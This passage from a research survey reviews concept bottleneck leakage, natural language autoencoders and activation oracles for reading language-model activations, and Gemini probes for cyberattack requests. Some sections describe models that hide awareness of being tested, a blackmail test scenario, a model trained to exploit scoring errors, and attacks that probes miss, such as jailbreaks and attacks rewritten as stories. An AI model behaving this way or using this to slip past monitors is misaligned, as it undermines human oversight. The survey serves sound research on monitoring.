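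Margeloiu and colleagues recommended independent training because of this, but leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network to output "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the right answer was now always no, and then froze it. A second network had to classify each digit as odd or even from those two scores alone. It was right 69% of the time, whereas the true labels would have allowed only 50%, because they were the same for every digit.

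A score reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does, so the scores sort the pictures by appearance even when every output is "no". The second network learned to use this information, although training never rewarded the first network for providing it.

Leakage doesn't show up in the usual measures of accuracy either. Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models that identified every concept correctly in computer-drawn scenes and had nearly the same task scores. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true labels, one model performed as well as a final part trained on true labels, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and leakage about the task ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the correlations for leakage between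 concepts were mostly a little lower.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace all this to the training objective, which requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In principle, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the concept loss.

They tested this by leaving some known properties of the images off the concept list and measuring how much the scores revealed about them beyond what the true concepts would. In one set of computer-drawn scenes, an ordinary network's internal representation removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about omitted properties related to the task, while a bottleneck's scores removed 18.1%. The scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about a property unrelated to the task. On bird photographs, 3.8% of the uncertainty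 about task-related properties was removed, with or without a bottleneck.

The title goes further than these numbers. A bottleneck did reduce the omitted information in several datasets, though not reliably and never to zero.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before computing the answer, so that 0.51 and 0.99 become the same input. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was still high with continuous scores, but rounding reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

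Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded scores as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious. They found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no outputs can capture a good deal about simple images, because the pattern of ones and zeros across many outputs is a code. Training the final part on true labels does not reward it for reading such a code, so combining this training with rounding is safer than rounding alone.

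Almudévar and colleagues keep the scores continuous but add a penalty when a score differs from a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All ravens and crows would then have to score near +3. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under their strongest penalty. Some task-related properties are missing from the concept list, and "omitted information" is the share of uncertainty about those properties that the scores remove.

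| Images | Omitted information, ordinary | Omitted information, penalty | Answers right, ordinary | Answers right, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (drawn scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

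In the first two rows, the remedy worked perfectly but made the model nearly useless. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this isn't a fault, because the listed concepts never contained enough information for the task and the high accuracy had come from other information. That diagnosis is right, but no developer would deploy the resulting model. For the small photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points and removed hardly any of the omitted information. A weak penalty did not lower accuracy on birds (78.3%) but left most of the leakage in place (3.4%).

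*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of task leakage to the training loss and replaces the final linear layer with one that can learn a separate curve for each concept. The paper reports drastically less leakage with about the same accuracy as a network without a bottleneck. The task, sorting news articles with pictures into categories, was an easy test of this, because even a bottleneck without these changes was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% without any bottleneck. The "true" concept values were similarity scores computed by other models, not human judgments. The leakage measure treats any extra information in those scores as part of the concept and so can't detect it.

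Another approach restricts which concepts can affect which answers. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the developer draws a graph of permitted connections. For pictures of clothes, "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on an irrelevant concept. This closes off many routes for leakage and makes an answer easier to trace. It doesn't by itself limit the information in a permitted score, so a continuous "tops" score could still separate T-shirts from pullovers.

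In some recent bottlenecks, as in those with random scores, the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports this for models whose concept layer and final layer are both linear. With random strings of letters as concepts, such a model was still more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. Tapli and colleagues make the choice of concepts affect accuracy by inserting a non-linear step between the network's features and the concept scores, but the scores can still leak information.

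*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that needs no predefined list of concepts. It computes its answer only from the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so the answer depends on them by construction. The latents' contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. In one example, a latent for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". There are no concept labels, so leakage relative to a label cannot arise. But someone has to name the latents afterwards, and the names can be wrong.

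### In defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) objects to the aim of most of this work in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Concept lists in real applications are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that future tasks will need. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to the list will do badly on reptiles however well it predicts the listed concepts. For the model to be accurate, the information that the input holds about the answer beyond the concepts, *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*), has to reach the output by some route.

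Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part *c̄*<sub>i</sub>, which an intervention changes, and a remainder *r*<sub>i</sub>, which it leaves alone. Writing *r* for all the remainders together, the conditions are:

- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*y*; *r* | *c*) ≈ *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*). The remainders hold everything relevant to the answer that the concepts lack.
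- **Localization:** *I*(*y*; *c̄*<sub>i</sub> | *r*<sub>i</sub>, *ĉ*<sub>−i</sub>) ≈ *I*(*y*; *c*<sub>i</sub> | *c*<sub>−i</sub>), where −*i* stands for all the other concepts. The part that an intervention changes adds as much about the answer as the true concept would.

To encourage both sufficiency and localization, training adds an extra loss, which is the task loss when all the concept scores are set to their true values. If interventions don't change the remainders and the final part is flexible enough, the lowest value of this loss is *H*(*y* | *c*, *r*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *I*(*y*; *r* | *c*). The data fix the first term, so minimising the loss maximises the second, which gives sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. If a concept's true value always appears in the same place,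 reading it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. One model had 22 concept scores plus 500 unlabelled numbers, which could leak a lot of information. With the extra loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck and did better under interventions. Without the extra loss, interventions had little effect on a model of the same type, so Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage *can* ruin them.

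The two models also used the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final layer. The leaky model and the independent one shared an average of 4.3 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the independent one.

This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage *necessarily* makes interventions useless, but a weaker defence of the explanations. Five large weights don't show how much of an answer comes from the concepts, because 500 smaller contributions can add up to more. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that many correct answers depended on the unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful and that a model without leakage can't explain the missing part either. But the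 user of a model without leakage can at least see everything its answer was based on, even when the answer is wrong.

How much this matters depends on the use. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the "tumour grade" score may come to carry information about spread too. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change that information, and the new recommendation could be dangerous. Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions are meant to exclude this case, since a correction would leave the information about spread unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage can severely impair interventions when new data differ from the training data.

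The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate variable for whatever the concept list leaves out, so that each named score can carry information only about its own concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues already use such a variable, and they limit how much the answer can rely on it. But when Mahinpei and colleagues added one for a missing concept, the named scores still carried extra information, and the variable didn't reliably capture the missing concept. Such a variable also seems to need a penalty on the named scores, or training with the true concept values in place of the predicted ones.

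### What a user can infer from each design

Suppose a network answers "ambulance" and displays "wheel: present" and "flashing light: present".

If the concepts come from an auxiliary head, they tell the user about the picture only as reliably as the head is accurate. They also show that the backbone encodes wheels, because the head reads them from it. The user can't infer that the wheels contributed to the answer "ambulance". To test that, they would need to change the activation, as they would with a probe.

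The user can infer much more from an independently trained bottleneck with rounded scores, because the displayed list determines the answer. They can work out what the answer would have been without the flashing light. But they still can't be sure that the output named "flashing light" detects flashing lights rather than, say, blue paint.

With continuous scores and joint training, the user can infer only that the answer depends on the number called "flashing light". To help show whether it also depends on the light itself, the developer can round the scores or replace them with true labels, then check whether accuracy drops. A large drop means the final part of the network was using more than the named concepts. Finding no drop is weaker evidence because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a model can respond well to interventions and still leak.

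If there is a side channel, the displayed concepts are at most part of the reason for an answer, and the user should know how large a part. The developer can estimate this by blanking out the side channel and counting how many answers change. If the network still answers "ambulance", the displayed concepts were enough for that answer. Otherwise, the network also needed information that the displayed concepts don't cover, perhaps the lettering on the side of the vehicle.

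## Can a language model describe the concepts in another model's activations?

Every concept output described so far depends on a list of concepts that someone writes before or after training. If a network recognises ambulances by their lettering and nobody thought to list "lettering", no output will correspond to it. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in ordinary language. It doesn't need a list, so its description can include anything people have words for.

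A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of an activation's values, while a verbalizer has billions of weights and broad knowledge of the world. This flexibility lets it write a plausible sentence about an activation even when it can't decode the activation.

### Questions with known answers

Patchscopes, an early method, requires no training. It takes one token's activation from the model under study (the target) and inserts it into a second language model, usually a copy of the target, while that model processes another prompt, such as "The name of the city is" (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). The second model then completes the prompt as if it had computed the activation itself.

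LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer on questions whose answers the researchers already know. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The right answer, which the researchers know from the instruction, is that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

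Activation oracles, introduced by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, extend this to about a million training examples. Besides questions about instructions, these include yes-or-no classification and predicting the words around an activation. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activations enter the oracle. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the oracle's own activation *r* at each placeholder becomes

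*r*′ = *r* + ‖*r*‖ *a* / ‖*a*‖

where *a* is an activation from the target. The oracle thus receives only the direction of *a*, scaled to a length its own layers can handle. Then it answers a question in the prompt, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

Researchers use a game to test verbalizers, also called oracles. They fine-tune a target model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever naming it. The oracle receives the target's activations but none of its text. With 20 possible words, an oracle that ignored the activations would be right at most 5% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues ran 6,000 trials with each of four oracles, which named the right word 22% to 43% of the time.

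Researchers can only train an oracle on questions they know how to answer, and a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was an unrelated, made-up story about why users pick memorable brand names.

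### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published a method in May 2026 that needs neither questions nor answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) judges a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The *verbalizer* *V* turns an activation *a* into a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* *R* turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *a*. The reconstruction loss is

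*L* = average of ‖*a* − *R*(*z*)‖²

with every activation scaled to length 1. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the latents.

Training has two stages:

1. **Summaries.** A model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore cut off many texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably be using there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.
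2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Each description earns the reward −‖*a* − *R*(*z*)‖², and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*L*<sub>0</sub>, where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss from always guessing the average activation. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. Training takes a lot of computing power. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

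Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "wheel" and "road" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If *s* stands for the swap, then

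*R*(*s*<sup>−1</sup>(*s*(*V*(*a*)))) = *R*(*V*(*a*))

so the reconstruction is exactly the same, although the text would mislead anyone who read it. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore certify that the words mean what they normally mean.

In practice, the NLAs seem to use mostly ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. But a description can be false and still support reconstruction. Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA that started from deliberately implausible summaries explained almost as much of the variance as a normal one (0.68 versus 0.70), although judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, versus 7.6% for the normal one.

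### Editing the description

If a description captures something the target uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit".

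The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation at the line break:

*a*<sub>new</sub> = *a* + α‖*a*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = *R*(*z*<sub>edited</sub>) − *R*(*z*<sub>original</sub>)

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

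Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added direction might make that word more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description raised the share of odd answers more than adding a random direction did. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

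Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change in activation that has the expected effect. They are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were right. One way to test that would be to make the same edit in a description of an unrelated text and add the resulting direction at the same line break. If the model produced "mouse" just as often, the verbalizer's original description would have had little to do with the success.

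### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, without mentioning its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for such cases in Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of each response, and a grader (another language model) counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. Together, the NLA and the grader form a concept output for "believes it is being tested".

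Nobody can observe what the model believes, so there are no true labels. The researchers instead made three changes that should raise or lower the belief:

- **Tests or real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 26% for a well-known coding test and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.
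- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction for evaluation awareness from two prompts, one of which stated that the model was undergoing testing. Adding this direction to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

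A critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), accepts that these manipulations show some internal state tracking the difference between evaluation and deployment. This falls short of showing a belief, because test questions have a recognisable format, which a model could represent without also representing that it is being tested. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, though this description fits the weaker reading. Steering left the prompts unchanged, so format can't explain its effect, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a direction for testing when researchers add one.

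The percentages also have no absolute meaning, because a response counts as aware if any one of 50 arbitrary tokens does. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the relevant sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

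### The text-only baseline

A verbalizer is useful for studying a model only if it conveys something that the model's input doesn't already reveal. Li and colleagues call this privileged information, and they checked whether standard tests of verbalizers require any. The tests cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to produce "dollar" from the activations. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question without the activations. They used two open models with eight billion weights each.

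| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies over the six kinds of fact. Since the text alone was enough to match the better verbalizer, these tests can't show whether a verbalizer reads knowledge from the target's activations. It could recover the words "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own training. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a model to rebuild the input text from Llama 3's activations at one layer and giving the result to an ordinary language model. On currencies, this scored 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the trained verbalizer at the same layer.

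To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the target on facts that the verbalizer had not been trained on. These were biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched what the names would suggest, 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and 0% when both the names and the attributes were made up. With the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was evidently inferring them from the names.

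In the reverse case, a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts gave some correct answers about a target that had not learned them, with accuracy ranging from 12% for countries to 45% for foods. The lower figures may be due to guessing alone, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

These experiments didn't include NLAs. They also may have used activations that contained little about the made-up attributes, since a linear probe that Li and colleagues fitted for those attributes was only 18% to 38% accurate. In that case, no verbalizer could have done well. Even so, the verbalizers should ideally have reported finding nothing instead of giving confident wrong answers.

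### Signs that verbalizers do read activations

The secret-word game is a better test because the text doesn't contain the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to 12 fine-tuned models that each hid one of three words: "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though the NLAs had learned only from the original models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

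Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizer activations that no text had produced. If you take the activation for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result should be close to the one for "queen". Over about 30,000 combinations of this kind, the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never included the subtracted word. We would expect a verbalizer that picked up only the general topic to mention "man" as well as "woman", so this one must respond to the activation's direction in some detail.

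In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested an NLA on information that a model has but doesn't state when asked. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. It answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the document under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. This is a clear exception to the text-only result. But the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so the information was hidden only from a weaker reader.

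NLAs can also help uncover a model's hidden motive. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, then asked automated auditors to find out why it behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, the auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### True accounts and near misses

Denamganaï tested whether a reader of the descriptions can tell a true account of a conversation from a very similar false one. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, then up to eight copies with one or two claims altered. Another language model had to find the true account using only the NLA's description. Some true accounts can be identified without evidence, so the score measures how much better the model did than when it was given a description of a different conversation.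 A score of 0% means the right description didn't help, and 100% means a perfect result.

The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, both open models. Using the conversation itself instead of the descriptions gave scores between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were far more useful when the false accounts came from other conversations, because they generally preserved a conversation's topic but lost most of the individual facts. An activation oracle did no better than the NLA, scoring 19% on Gemma, although Denamganaï gave it only the generic request "Describe this text."

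The last experiment tested whether a hint had *caused* the target's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from a transcript. The hints included things like a professor's opinion. Denamganaï determined whether the hint had caused the answer by running the same question without it. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, though it had the advantage of being trained for this one task. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers of the descriptions scored at most 8%. An auditor who relied on them would have missed the hint's influence.

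### Claims the text does not support

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often NLA descriptions contain claims with no basis in the source text. A language model split each description into claims and labelled each claim "supported" if the text stated or implied it, "contradicted" if the text ruled it out, and "unsupported" otherwise. The first two labels required an exact quotation from the text.

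In descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. These claims made up more than half of the words. For example, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names.

Given only one of these descriptions, another language model could still pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It could also answer questions about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy.

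Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs for three open models to see how the errors develop. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims also became more common. The correlation between reconstruction and an index of defects was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. That index also counts unclear and repetitive writing, so the correlations don't measure false claims alone. The share of claims that were unsupported, or the share of the text they occupied, rose by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

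This is less surprising given that the reward measures how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text named a specific chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". That title is still an excellent cue for reconstructing an activation about Korean dynasties. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction most, followed by false claims on the right topic, then unrelated ones. A false but relevant detail can therefore still increase the reward.

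Lek and colleagues found that the reward can also ignore true information. If μ(*z*) is the average of all the activations that lead to the description *z*, the lowest possible loss is

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. Without a description, the reconstructor's best guess is the average of the four directions, which is zero, and the loss is 2. A true description that rules out "up" and "down" doesn't reduce the loss, because left and right also average to zero. Flow-NLA, an alternative to ordinary NLAs, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up with the help of the description, so knowing that the answer is left or right becomes useful. Compared with ordinary NLAs, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81%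 to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions remained broadly as useful.

Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

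All these figures measure whether the source text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true of the target's computation. "The model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" would count as unsupported because the first line of the couplet doesn't mention a rabbit, yet it may be exactly right. Most claims from a perfect verbalizer might be unsupported if it described only the target's unspoken reasoning. A claim can also match the text and have nothing to do with what the target was computing. The rate of over 75% is therefore not an error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody has been able to measure. But three incompatible names for the same singer can't all be insights into the model, and the verbalizer writes about reasoning as fluently as it writes about names.

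### How sure is the verbalizer?

A verbalizer's answer doesn't show how likely it is to be right. Torrielli and colleagues compared methods for measuring confidence in the answers given in the secret-word game. The table gives the range across their four oracles for three of these methods. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Answers right | AUROC |
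|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Oracle's probabilities for the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' written confidence scores were useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In two trials with a model that hid the word "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement among repeated answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

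Choosing among the 20 words worked best, partly because the oracles otherwise tended to write generic answers such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of the trials with this kind of error, the oracle still gave the right word the highest probability of the 20, so it had more information than it wrote down. But this method requires a fixed list of possible answers, which verbalizers were supposed to replace.

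Repeated answers can also agree and still be wrong. A verbalizer that infers a person's favourite food from their name, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, could give the same wrong answer 20 times. This is less likely in this game, because the input text offers little to support a consistent wrong guess.

### Concepts an oracle learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained specifically on the model being audited gave worse results than an oracle trained on the model it was fine-tuned from. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on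 a copy that hid the same word.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on one of its late layers could identify the hidden word far more often than the one-in-five chance rate. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers made the word considerably more likely to appear in its answer.

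The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in all the training activations, whatever the question was. The evidence comes from one model and five words, and a probe could be recognising the fine-tuned copy rather than the word itself. Still, the result suggests that a verbalizer adapted to the model it is meant to audit might learn to leave out a hidden goal that is always present.

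### Recurring themes and single details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's claims about the theme of a text, such as "Joseon dynasty historical records", were true more often than its claims about particular names or quotations. When they ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

A recurring theme in the descriptions can be a good reason to investigate further. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions of its activations kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about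 to use and rarely any other. So the researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

A theme that recurs across tokens is weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and a verbalizer that tends to mention tests will mention them at many tokens. The Russian case was convincing because other languages were nearly absent. Researchers who find a recurring theme should likewise run the verbalizer on similar texts where the theme ought to be missing.

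A single detail in a description deserves much less trust. In the rhyme experiment, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Readers can catch that error by checking the prompt, but they can't check a single remark about the model's intentions that way. Such a remark is at most a hypothesis to test with a probe or an intervention.

The absence of a theme is even weaker evidence. The descriptions never mentioned the hints that had changed the model's answers, and even when a model was hiding a word, most descriptions didn't contain the word. So an auditor who finds no sign of deception in 50 descriptions has learned rather little about whether the model is deceptive.

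## How well do concept outputs work in practical use?

Many concept outputs are used as alarms. A company that offers a language model may want to know which requests ask for help with a cyberattack, and a probe can flag them with very little compute. The probe for harmful intent in Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.999, but that figure does not measure how many attacks a probe will catch at a false-alarm rate the company can tolerate, or how well it will work on much longer prompts.

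### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for this purpose. The findings informed the probes Google has since added to public versions of Gemini. Security experts labelled short prompts as attacks or as harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The researchers also used ordinary chat and coding requests as harmless examples.

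They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and some conversations. They chose each probe's threshold on one set of prompts and tested the probe on others that differed from the training data. For comparison, they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify each prompt.

| Test prompts | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
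|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
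| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe failed on very long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. The long harmless prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, mostly code, and the researchers hid the long attacks in similar material. A 200-token request makes up about 0.02% of such a prompt, so it hardly changes the average score.

Using only the highest-scoring token has the opposite problem, since a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will probably score high by accident. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. The selected probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

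score = max<sub>t</sub> [ Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> ], with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the score of token *j* and α<sub>j</sub> is its learned weight. This probe caught 97% of the long attacks although its training data contained no long prompts. Training another probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but required 22 times the resources.

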